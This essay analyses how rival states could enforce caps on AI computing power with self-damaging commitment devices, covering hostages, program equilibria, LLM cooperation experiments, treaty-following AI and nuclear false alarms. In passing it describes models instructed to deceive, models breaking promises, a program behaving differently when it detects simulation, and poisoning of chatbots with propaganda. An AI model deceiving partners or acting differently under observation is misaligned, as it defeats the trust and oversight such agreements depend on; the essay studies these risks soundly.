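Without a hostage, the supplier has to charge 40 to make up for cancelled orders. The buyer then turns down goods worth 30, although they would cost only 20 to make. A hostage that goes to the supplier covers the lost investment, so the price falls and the buyer cancels only when the goods are worth less than they cost to make. A destroyed hostage also discourages cancellation but compensates nobody, and in this example it leaves the buyer worse off than having no hostage.

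A supplier that values the hostage may want it more than the contract, and may try to claim it in ways that are hard to prove. Williamson describes suppliers who provoke a breach by withholding information, or by keeping to the letter of the contract while cooperating as little as possible. A supplier might also buy cheaper equipment than promised and then use a technicality to claim a hostage set at the full price.

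Williamson illustrates his remedy with a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage. The king should send the "ugly princess", because losing her would hurt him just as much but her captor would have less reason to keep her. Williamson recommends this kind of hostage when it is needed only to tell reliable buyers from unreliable ones. If the supplier also needs protection against losses, it must be able to make use of the hostage.

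Rival states would also be tempted to plant evidence that causes a false alarm in each other's devices. Suppose one state could raise the chance of a false alarm by 10 percentage points this way. If the alarm transferred a stake of 56 to that state, planting the evidence would be worth 5.6 to it on average, nearly three times the 2 that the deal itself adds. If the device destroyed the stake instead, the state would gain less from planting evidence, although it might still want its rival weakened.

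Chips held abroad raise the same problem, because the host might want them for itself. Petrie and colleagues propose rules that could help, under which chips run only if they can confirm that they are near a trusted landmark. A host that seized such chips could deprive the owner of them but would find them hard to use elsewhere.

How much compensation matters depends on what a breach would do to the victim. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) distinguishes a hostage's power to bind the giver from its power to compensate the other party. An employee who buys a house near a new job has a reason to stay, but the employer gets nothing if the employee leaves. A contract to repay training costs gives the employee a reason to stay and also compensates the employer if the employee leaves. In Raub's model, the hostage has to provide compensation if the risk of things going wrong through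 nobody's fault is high, but binding the giver can be enough if that risk is small. Raub also reports that, in experiments, hostages that compensate have a strong effect on trust and cooperation.

The experiments involved games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which a cheated player can still benefit from compensation. A state that has lost its independence may not be able to keep any chips it receives. If a breach could bring a decisive advantage, destroying the stake seems better than transferring it, because compensation would be worth little and a transfer would give the rival a reason to invent a breach. For a modest cap whose breach both states would survive, handing over at least part of the stake makes more sense.

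### Sharing the gains in advance

Transfers can also encourage cooperation without a penalty for cheating. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study players who agree before a game to give each other a fixed share of what they earn. The payments are due whether or not anyone cheats, so the players don't have to detect cheating or risk penalizing an honest player by mistake.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. If each keeps a fraction *s* of their own earnings, defecting adds only *s* to what a player ends up with. Cooperating adds 3(1 − *s*), the player's share of the other's gain. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whenever

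3(1 − *s*) > *s*,

which is true as long as each player keeps less than three quarters. In a three-player version where everyone's conduct affects everyone else equally, the limit falls to three fifths. It returns to three quarters if each player's conduct affects only one other, because players then have to share only with the one whose conduct affects them.

The same method applies to the two states with capped AI programmes. When a successful breach was worth 5, each state could keep just under 60% of its payoff. If a breach were worth 50, each state could keep less than 6%, and no government would agree to that.

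Willis and colleagues assume that the players have a common currency and can make binding agreements. But states cannot hand over 40% of a military lead, and one with a decisive advantage could stop paying. The scheme therefore requires the kind of commitment that a self-damaging device is supposed to create. Sharing could still be useful alongside such a device, because a state that received part of the other's income from AI would have less to gain from a breach, and a smaller stake would be enough to deter it.

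### Locking, destroying and timing

A device that locks its owner's assets can undo some of the harm from a false alarm. In the example where a breach is worth 50, suppose an owner who can prove its innocence recovers half of what it lost. The largest stake it would accept then rises from 40 to 80. Because about 54 is enough to deter a breach, any stake between about 54 and 80 would now work, whereas none did before.

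But someone may steal or sell the key to a lock. The cheating state could also buy its release, as with Schelling's bet on the house, in this case by offering its rival a share of the gains. Destruction would prevent such a deal because the two sides would have nothing left to negotiate over.

Cryptography could offer either option. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre whose outgoing data is encrypted with keys from both sides, so that neither can read it without the other. They propose this mainly as a safeguard against secret copying, but it could also serve as a penalty. A state could lock the other's data by withholding its own key, or make the data permanently unreadable by deleting that key.

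Patell and Guest let the negotiators decide how long a lock lasts and how quickly the damage builds up. A longer lock is a larger penalty, but only up to a point. AI chips soon become outdated, so locking them for five years may be little different from destroying them. Leaders who expect to win within months also may not care much about the fifth year of a lock.

Gradual damage gives an honest owner time to object. Suppose a device shuts down a tenth of a state's computing capacity each week. An owner who needs two weeks to prove its innocence temporarily loses a fifth of its capacity. But a state that needs three weeks to win a war would still have 70% of its capacity at the end of the war. A compromise would be to lock everything at once and destroy it only if the owner failed to clear itself by a deadline, but the owner would then have to trust whoever judged its defence. Patell and Guest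 expect that the larger the proposed penalty, the more certainty owners will demand that an adversary cannot fake the evidence.

### Who has to feel the loss

In Friedman's view, Stephen overestimated how much William was worth to John. It would be the same mistake to build a device that threatens something a state's leaders can easily spare. How well the device deters a breach depends on how bad the damage seems to the people who would order the breach.

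Any stake whose loss would fall mainly on civilians has a serious weakness, because leaders may care less about harm to the public than about harm to themselves. If they gave harm to ordinary households a tenth of the weight, a device that had to threaten them with a loss of 55 would need to do 550 of damage to the population, and a false alarm would do just as much. Leaders who face elections may take public hardship more seriously, but a rival could not be sure how much more. A government might also blame the foreigners who had insisted on the device, and come out of the crisis more popular.

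There is also a moral objection. The people who would suffer had no part in the breach and probably could not have prevented it. Stephen could change his mind about William, but once an automatic device had cut the power to a hospital, it would be too late to show mercy.

Military data centres are a better choice, because leaders need them for their own plans. But many data centres do both military and civilian work, and shutting one down could also stop payments or medical services. A state would have to separate the military work from the civilian work before it connected a device, and doing so would show its rival which sites its armed forces depended on.

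## How can each side's promise depend on the other's?

After a state connects its stake to a device, it has to arm the device by switching it on and giving up the power to switch it off unilaterally. The state that arms first is bound while its rival is still free to cheat, so each state wants its own device armed only if the other's is.

### Who arms first?

The earlier game shows how much a state could lose by going first. In that game, a state gets 5 for breaching alone, 3 if both comply, 1 if both breach and 0 for complying alone. Suppose each state has a device with a stake of 3 and the same 5% chance of a false alarm as before. If both arm their devices, both comply and each can expect 2.85. If only A arms, B breaches. A still does better by complying, because a breach would probably set off its own device, but it can expect only −0.15. The table gives A's payoff and then B's.

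| | B arms | B does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | 2.85, 2.85 | −0.15, 5 |
| A does not arm | 5, −0.15 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each state is better off not arming its device, whatever the other does. So far, the device has only moved the commitment problem to an earlier step. Agreeing to arm at the same hour doesn't help, because each state would still gain by leaving its device off.

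One solution is to change the trigger so that the device doesn't damage its owner if the other side broke the cap first. If B then refuses to arm and breaches, A can breach too, and both get 1, just as they would without a deal. A therefore loses nothing by arming first, and B has a reason to arm because arming is the only way B can get 2.85.

This exemption has drawbacks, though. A's device now has to judge B's conduct as well as A's, and A would gain by faking a breach by B. The exemption also doesn't help A if A discovers B's breach too late to catch up. Finally, a large enough stake had removed the risk that two armed states would abandon the cap out of mutual suspicion, but the exemption brings that risk back, because A now does best to breach if it expects B to.

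The other solution is to make each device's arming conditional on the other's. If both devices follow the rule "arm if the other device is armed", each will wait for the other forever. Computer scientists and game theorists have found several ways to avoid this deadlock.

### Programs that read each other

A program equilibrium is a stable outcome of a game in which players submit programs that can read one another's code. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and its further formal development to Tennenholtz in 2004. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma is short enough for DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, to print it in a single sentence. Adapted to the arming decision, it looks like this:

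    if the other program's code is identical to this code: arm
    otherwise: stay off

Neither program has to wait for the other's decision. Each compares two texts, and both texts exist before either device does anything.

Suppose both states submit this program. The texts match, both devices arm, and each state can expect 2.85. If A submits a different program instead, the texts no longer match, so B's device stays off whatever A's program does. A then gets 1 if its own device stays off and −0.15 if it arms. Both are worse than 2.85, so A has no reason to switch, and neither does B. Submitting the program is also safe, because it never arms a state's device unless the other state's device arms too.

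The weakness is that the texts have to match exactly. An extra space or a renamed variable keeps both devices off, even if the two programs would do the same thing in every situation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

This matters less for two states negotiating a treaty than for strangers who write their programs separately. The states can agree on one text that lists both stakes, and each can install a copy. Trouble is more likely later if the devices keep comparing their code, because a security patch that one side installs a day early would switch both off.

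### Arming on proof

A more tolerant program bases its decision on what the other program will do, however that program is written. One version searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will arm. It arms if it finds one and otherwise stays off. When two such programs meet, proving that either will arm seems to require first proving that the other will, so one might expect both to stay off.

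In fact they both arm, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal proof system strong enough to do arithmetic can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X itself. The argument has five steps.

1. Let X be the statement "both programs arm".
2. Suppose that X has a proof. Each program's search will then turn up a proof that the other arms, so each program arms, and X is true.
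3. Step 2 relies only on what the two programs' code does, so the system can itself prove "if X has a proof, then X is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove X.
5. Both searches find that proof, and both devices arm.

A real program can't search forever, so its time limit must be long enough for it to find the proof. If the proof system never proves anything false, the program will not arm its own device for a partner whose device stays off.

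Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, doubts that this could work outside theory. Barasz and colleagues achieved it in 2014, but only for agents written in a purpose-built fragment of logic. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary. He also describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's code. Attempts to analyse that code went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

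These objections apply mainly to programs whose authors may not want anyone to understand them. Two states that both want a deal could write short programs that are easy to prove things about. Each could also supply the proof with its program, so the other side would only have to check it.

### Arming on simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that needs no proof. With a small probability, say 5%, it arms without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see what that program does when facing it, and does the same.

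Each program has a 5% chance of arming without simulating the other, which keeps the simulations from continuing forever. Otherwise, A's program would simulate B's, which would simulate A's, and so on. The average depth is 20 layers, and the chance of going past 100 is about 0.6%. The innermost program arms, the one simulating it copies that decision, and so does every program above it, so both devices arm however deep the simulation goes.

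Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Cooper and colleagues point out that programs based on simulation respond identically to any two programs that behave the same, so a renamed variable or a harmless patch makes no difference.

With this method, A's device mistakenly arms 5% of the time even if B's program always stays off. That lowers A's expected payoff by about 0.06. B's expected payoff from staying off is 1.2, much less than the 2.85 it would get by arming. Lowering the 5% probability makes the mistake rarer but the simulation longer. At 0.1%, the average depth is 1,000 layers. The method also fails if a program can detect that it is in a simulation, because it could then arm in the simulation and stay off in reality.

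### What conditional commitments can achieve

Commitments like these can make a very wide range of outcomes stable, a kind of result game theorists call a "folk theorem". In 2010 Kalai and co-authors proved a "commitment folk theorem" for games between two players who can each submit a device that acts on their behalf and responds to the other's device. Any outcome can then be an equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as they could guarantee themselves against the most hostile opponent. As DiGiovanni and Clifton explain, each device carries out its part of the agreed outcome if the other device matches the plan and punishes the other player if it doesn't.

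The theorem assumes that each device can identify the other with certainty and that nobody can alter a device after submitting it. The players also have to know each other's payoffs, and they may need a shared source of randomness, such as a public coin toss, to coordinate on some outcomes.

Businesses already make conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, in which each party promises to perform on condition that the other makes the same promise. Another example is a seller's pledge to match any competitor's price. If every seller makes that pledge, none gains customers by undercutting, and all can charge what a monopolist would. The sellers benefit at their customers' expense, and two states could likewise use linked devices to make a deal that harms a third.

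DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the folk theorem to players with private information, which was Fearon's other explanation for why rational states fight. In their main example, two countries dispute a territory, and country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could show which by admitting inspectors, but they would also find its weak point, which country 1 could then attack. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks it unlikely enough that country 2 is strong, it makes a low offer, which leads to war when country 2 is in fact strong.

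In the model, a device can control what its owner reveals and does. Country 2's device would open the country to inspection only if country 1's device ruled out an attack on the weak point. Country 1 would learn nothing if it submitted any other device. With devices like these, every outcome that wastes nothing can be an equilibrium if each player, given its private information, expects to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets.

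The extension also assumes that players can prove what they reveal, so that nobody can pass off a weak army as a strong one, and that they start from the same beliefs about how likely each possibility is. An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) did not require players to prove what they revealed, but it covered only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying.

The same problem arises with a cap on computing power. A state that opens its data centres to show it has kept the cap also shows its rival which sites to bomb. A device that released the locations only to a suitably armed rival would reduce that danger, but the rival would still know them if the deal later collapsed.

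### From fixed actions to changed payoffs

In the theory of program equilibrium, a program makes its player's move. No small program can make a state keep to a cap on computing power, because thousands of people and many AI systems decide what the state builds. But a small program can decide whether to arm a device, so program equilibrium can govern that decision. Once armed, the device gives its owner a reason to comply with the cap.

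This division of labour keeps the main advantage of Leskelä's automated mechanisms, because the other side has to read only the device, which can be a few hundred lines of code that an inspector can check in an afternoon. But the owner can still breach, so the device needs a stake, which would be unnecessary if a program fixed the owner's action.

Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that program equilibrium becomes difficult when players can't inspect all of the code or can change it after inspection. Both problems also apply to the device, so each side needs a way to confirm that the code it has read is the code that runs.

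The closest formal match to a self-damaging device is a theorem in Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*. In the model, players commit before a game to destroy some of their own payoff if particular outcomes occur. They commit in rounds, and each player can commit only a small amount per round. After each round everyone votes on whether to continue, and a single refusal ends the process. The players then play the game with the commitments made so far.

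For the cap, each state could pledge in every round to lose another 0.1 if it breaches while the other complies. If the devices make no mistakes, the pledged losses reach 2 after 20 rounds, which cancels the gain from cheating, and both states can comply. If one state skips a round, the other stops pledging, and both go back to building freely for a payoff of 1. Neither state is ever exposed, because its pledges don't apply if it breaches in response to the other's breach. Geffner and colleagues prove that this approach can reach any outcome that every player prefers to the original equilibrium, without anyone having to destroy anything.

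Each step is limited because large commitments can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, two drivers are heading towards each other. If only the first swerves, it gets 1 and the second gets 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If they crash, each loses 10. The first driver can pledge to pay 20 if it swerves while the second goes straight. Going straight is then its best choice whatever the second does, so the second has to swerve. Compared with the outcome where only the first swerves, the first driver gains 1 and the second loses 2, and nobody pays the 20. In the paper, the 20 would go to the second driver, but the threat would work equally well if the money were destroyed.

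States could follow the gradual protocol by connecting one data centre at a time. Each connection would have to be small compared with the value of the whole deal, and the early ones would give both sides practice with the equipment while little was at risk. But a decisive advantage could not be split up in the same way. If a single secret breach might bring one, the devices would not deter a breach until the last few data centres were connected.

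### More than one stable outcome

Under the folk theorem, bad outcomes can be stable as well as good ones. If both states submit a program that always stays off, each gets 1 and neither gains by changing its own program. Lopsided deals can be stable too. Suppose A always complies, while B tosses a coin each year to decide whether to comply or breach. On average, A gets 1.5 and B gets 4. Both do better than the 1 they can guarantee themselves, so a pair of devices could hold them to this arrangement.

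Glass gives a reason to think rivals would avoid the worst of these outcomes. A player who is unsure what the other will submit should not choose a program if some alternative does at least as well against every plausible opponent and better against at least one. This rules out "always stay off", because Tennenholtz's program does just as well against a partner that never arms and much better against a copy of itself.

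This argument doesn't help the states choose between an even deal and a lopsided one. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) call the general problem of predicting which equilibrium players will choose "unsolved and arguably unsolvable". They look instead for commitments that leave both players better off however the game would have gone without them.

In their example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part with its navy or by a diplomatic announcement. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both do, they fight and each loses 10. The countries agree to write down their choices in private instead of acting on them, and then to carry out a milder version of the outcome. Now if both choose to announce, each gets 3.2. If only one chooses its navy, it still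 gets 5, but the other gets 2. If both choose their navies, each loses 5.5.

The countries don't have to agree on who should back down, as long as they expect to make the same choices on paper as they would have made at sea. That expectation is a strong assumption, because a country may be bolder on paper once it knows that a clash would be less harmful. Still, rivals who can't agree on how to divide a prize could use a scheme like this to limit the damage from their disagreement.

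### Experiments with language models

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models can use such commitments. The researchers' software enforced every contract, so the players had no reason to doubt the contracts, and they could lose only points. The results are therefore better evidence of whether AI systems can write and understand conditional commitments than of whether states would trust them.

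Each model must be able to read its partner's program accurately, because a model that misreads it may arm alone. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers had removed comments and telling names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance, which is a drawback for Oesterheld's method. Newer models would probably score higher, but an error rate of one in eight would be far too high for a decision about arming.

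Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game of collecting coins on a grid. Each program received its opponent's code, and the models could rewrite their programs over ten rounds of play. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

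The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round, then relied increasingly on the opponent's past behaviour. Access to each other's code made cooperation possible but did not ensure it. In a simulated population where successful types became more common, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the starting mix, while in the coin game the plain score-maximisers always won.

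Glass used strategies written in plain language instead of code. In his game, one player sees the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum of 60 equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and worked out what the first player would do. Of the nine strategies, "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with Opus 4.6 on at least 78 of the 81 decisions.

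When two copies of Mirror play each other, the rule is consistent with both players sharing or both taking. Claude, which judged the game, chose sharing, and Glass attributes this to the model and not to the strategy. Two states that relied on a rule like Mirror would therefore depend on the tendencies of whichever model interpreted it. They could avoid this by specifying in the rule what happens when two copies meet.

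In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0% means everyone got what they would get if all defected, and 100% means everyone got what they would get if all cooperated.

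| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain | After better-scoring models became more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 23–32% | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The mediator is the closest of these to conditional arming. It is a published rule that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, and its moves can depend on who else has delegated. The contracts moved points between players according to the players' actions. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on them. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it stable for everyone to delegate. Mediators did worse than contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models, often failed to delegate even when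 a good mediator was available.

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these arrangements if play is likely enough to continue and, with reputation, if players can see far enough into their partners' histories. But universal defection was also an equilibrium under all of them, so the theory alone could not predict how well each would work. The results ranged from 23% to 80%.

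*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty that resembles a self-damaging device. Two copies of the same model crossed a small board of red and blue squares, spending a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each began with chips of only one colour, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to spend chips on each other's later steps, but nothing forced them to keep those promises. Across six models, players broke these promises 32% of the time, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

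In some games, the players could also negotiate a contract before they moved. If the contract was coded, software transferred the promised chips automatically, and a player who had too few left to transfer scored zero for the whole game. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with a coded contract and 61% of games with no contract.

A contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each turn, lowered the figure to 46%. These contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but usually not enough for both players to finish, so the players still had to trade. With a contract in ordinary language, they traded less and nearly always cited the contract when they refused an offer. An ambiguous agreement thus did worse than none, which supports keeping a device's terms in code where possible.

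On boards where one player could finish alone and the other couldn't, the coded contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. Most models played each board only once under each type of contract. They may also have bargained badly, since the stronger player could have asked for more. But a state ahead in AI would be in a similar position to the stronger player. It would have little reason to arm a device unless the terms gave it something it could not get alone.

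## How would the device know that the deal was broken?

Code can enforce a cap on computing power only if it receives an accurate measurement of the computing power in use. Every trigger has to detect what happened, determine whether it counts as a breach, and determine whether to fire. Each step can fail separately. A meter may misread the load at a data centre. Even if the reading is accurate, the two states may interpret the relevant clause differently. And the trigger may fire over a real breach that is too small to justify destroying the site.

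### Terms that a sensor can settle

Some terms require almost no judgment to check. If the deal limits a site to 100 megawatts and the meter reads 130, the site is over the limit. Similarly, a missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace has to check little more than its own location.

A ban on first strikes is much harder to check, because no sensor can measure whether an attack was designed to prevent retaliation. More concrete wording also leaves gaps. Patell and Guest discuss an American bill from 2014 that defined a "significant armed conflict" as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week or that the president expects to last that long. A first strike with AI-enabled weapons might involve no troops and be over in a day. They also note that the US government did not count its air strikes on Libya in 2011 as "hostilities", or those on Syria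 in 2018 as war in the constitutional sense. A government accused of breaking a deal could make similar arguments.

Negotiators can replace a term that is hard to check with a measurable one, such as a limit on electricity use instead of a ban on dangerous AI research. The limit will miss some breaches, because better chips or algorithms let a state do more research with the same electricity. It will also treat some innocent conduct as a breach, such as running extra cooling in a heatwave. Leskelä's objection that simple mechanisms cannot represent most interesting agreements applies here. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that even a simple trigger is hard to design without a good understanding of its surroundings and of what the other parties might do.

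### What AI could add

An AI model could apply the whole agreement to cases that its drafters did not foresee. Suppose the deal limits "data centres", and one state spreads a forbidden training run across thousands of office buildings. Meters at the listed sites would register nothing unusual. A model given the treaty's text, its stated purpose and evidence of the activity in the offices could conclude that the offices together were a data centre.

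Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, describe AI agents that would carry out a state's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Before accepting a goal or acting on a plan, such an agent could go through these steps:

1. It looks for possible conflicts between the plan and the treaty.
2. It finds the provision that the plan might breach and works through the plausible readings.
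3. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant law, or the rulings of a body that the treaty names, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the states have accepted.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses. Otherwise, it can go ahead.

An agent of this kind refuses to take forbidden actions rather than punishing them, so it is a form of foreclosure guarantee. It also checks only its own plans. A trigger would have to apply the same reasoning to the conduct of soldiers, companies and other AI systems, using incomplete and possibly forged evidence. A trigger's mistakes would also do more harm. Officials can give a job to a person if an agent wrongly refuses it, but a trigger that fires by mistake may destroy the data centre.

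Maas and Olasunkanmi gather mixed evidence on how well models interpret international law. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup moot court competition. The arguments received average to superior scores, although the judges found their substantive analysis weak. In another, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the right method for identifying unwritten international law but did not use it. The models relied on sources such as reports by non-profits instead of evidence of what states do. A wrong method may still give the right answer in familiar cases, but a trigger would depend on the model most in unfamiliar ones.

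### Who interprets the treaty?

The AI could apply the rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Under these rules, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and practice, and may turn to the negotiating records if the meaning is still unclear.

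These rules can have several defensible readings. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect each state to want an agent that picks the reading that favours its interests, as government lawyers do. If the agents only refuse forbidden actions, each side might carry out the treaty slightly differently, and the parties might tolerate that. The same bias would be much more harmful in a trigger, because a device that resolved every doubt in its owner's favour would never fire in a disputed case. Language models already tend to tell users what they want to hear, and a trained model might have a stronger, hidden bias. The two states would do better to agree on one model and install identical copies of it.

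The other option is a court or arbitration panel set up by the treaty, whose rulings the AI would follow. The panel could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance, which would settle some disagreements before anything was at stake. However, its rulings might drift so far from what the states intended that one of them withdraws. A panel that takes a year to hear a dispute would also be too slow to decide whether a self-damaging device should fire, though it could decide whether to release assets that the device has already locked.

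### Deceiving the trigger

The owner gains by hiding a breach, and a rival may gain by fabricating one so that the device harms an innocent owner. How easy it is to hide or fabricate a breach depends on the term. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that if a treaty promises regular transfers of technology, the recipient will soon notice that they have stopped. A cyberattack on protected infrastructure may be just as visible, but it is hard to prove whose AI agents carried it out, so a rival could stage an attack and blame the owner. A ban on using AI to automate AI research is easier to evade, because a breach inside a state's own networks might stay hidden for a long time. The owner could also work through a secret data centre or a nominally private company.

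If an AI model interprets the treaty, a rival could corrupt the records of how states have applied it. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. The network was publishing as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models, and later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Limiting the AI to an authenticated archive would reduce this danger but would not protect the sensors.

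Patell and Guest compare faking a signal with suppressing one. An attacker who wants to keep an active shield locked has to suppress the signs of its attack, and jamming may be enough, while a rival who wants to set off automatic degradation has to produce a false signal. If the device accepts only authenticated messages, the rival may have to forge sensor evidence or get a false message past the cryptography, which may be harder than jamming. But with physical sensors such as radar or seismic detectors, creating a false reading may be easier than hiding every trace of a real event.

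That comparison is about what a rival would have to do, whereas a cheating owner needs only to suppress the signal, and the equipment is in its own buildings. The designers therefore have to decide what the device does when a signal stops. If it treats silence as compliance, the owner can cut the cable to hide a breach, but if it treats silence as a breach, the rival can cut the cable to trigger the device. A possible compromise is a temporary lock that starts when the signal stops and ends once inspectors have restored the connection and found nothing wrong.

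### The Soviet Perimeter system

Silence was one of the trigger conditions in Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear control system that Leskelä used as an example of an automated commitment. Perimeter was designed for retaliation rather than self-damage, but its designers also had to build a trigger that would work when the leadership could not give the order.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station part of the codes needed to launch missiles. If equipment there detected nuclear explosions nearby and lost contact with the general staff, it would form a launch order and send it to special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order directly to the missiles. In a test in November 1984, one of these rockets relayed an order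 to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives people a larger role than the common description of Perimeter as a machine that sensors alone could set off. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would switch on in a crisis after warning the adversary. The leadership did not give the idea enough support, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI and security, also leaves the final decision to a junior officer in a bunker. How much freedom the operators had is unknown, but Podvig's documents are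 better evidence than the common description on whether a launch needed a human decision.

The system may even have been meant to slow decisions down. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Wired interviews in which two people familiar with the system said it was meant to restrain the Soviet side. Leaders who were sure that Moscow could retaliate would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

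Perimeter's main safeguard would not work in a self-damaging device. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command. This requirement did not weaken the threat, because leaders who feared an attack would want to send the command. But leaders who had just broken an agreement would not want to send a command that allowed the device to damage their own side.

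### The false alarms of 1980

On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, began to show an attack. In less than two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Four minutes later, the display showed 2,020 missiles. The national command centre's screen then began to show missiles too, and soon indicated that 220 had hit. Pacific Command sent its airborne command post into the air. But NORAD, the American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, reported no attack, because neither its radars nor its satellites had detected one. The alert ended after about half an hour.

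The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, traces the alarm to a faulty minicomputer. The computer should have sent only zeros when there were no missiles to report, but it had begun to insert random 2s. Engineers changed the software to catch a repeat, but three days later the fault came back undetected and the crews started their engines again. The same fault had already made 2,020 missiles appear on the screen for six seconds on 28 May.

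A device that fired based on that display would have destroyed its owner's assets three times in ten days. A one-minute delay would have prevented only the first mistake, but requiring confirmation from radars or satellites would have prevented all three.

This check had also worked seven months earlier, when false input caused the warning. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's systems reported a missile drill as a real attack (UPI, 2019). Crews went on alert, but six minutes later satellite data failed to confirm the warning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). A saboteur could deliberately cause the same kind of false warning.

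In a memo that Time later reported, Brown assured Carter that nobody would take an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. A fully automatic self-damaging device could take such an action on that kind of information.

Even rare errors add up over the life of a treaty. If errors are independent, a 1% yearly chance of a false alarm becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, over ten years. If both states have such a device, the chance that at least one fires by mistake is about 18%. If one device monitors ten terms, each with its own 1% yearly risk, its chance of a false alarm over ten years is about 63%. Adding terms to make a simple mechanism represent a complex deal can therefore make the device too dangerous to own.

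### Safeguards and what they cost

Independent sensors reduce errors with the least loss of credibility. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of breaches and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, as in the earlier game. The table shows the results for three sensors under different rules.

| Rule for firing | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a breach | Sensors the owner must silence | Sensors a rival must fake |
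|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 5% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.9% | 3 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97.2% | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0.01% | 72.9% | 1 | 3 |

Requiring all three sensors to agree nearly eliminates accidental false alarms, but it lets the owner defeat the device by silencing whichever sensor is easiest to reach. Requiring two to agree is better in every respect than relying on one, and would allow a workable stake in the earlier example of a breach worth 50.

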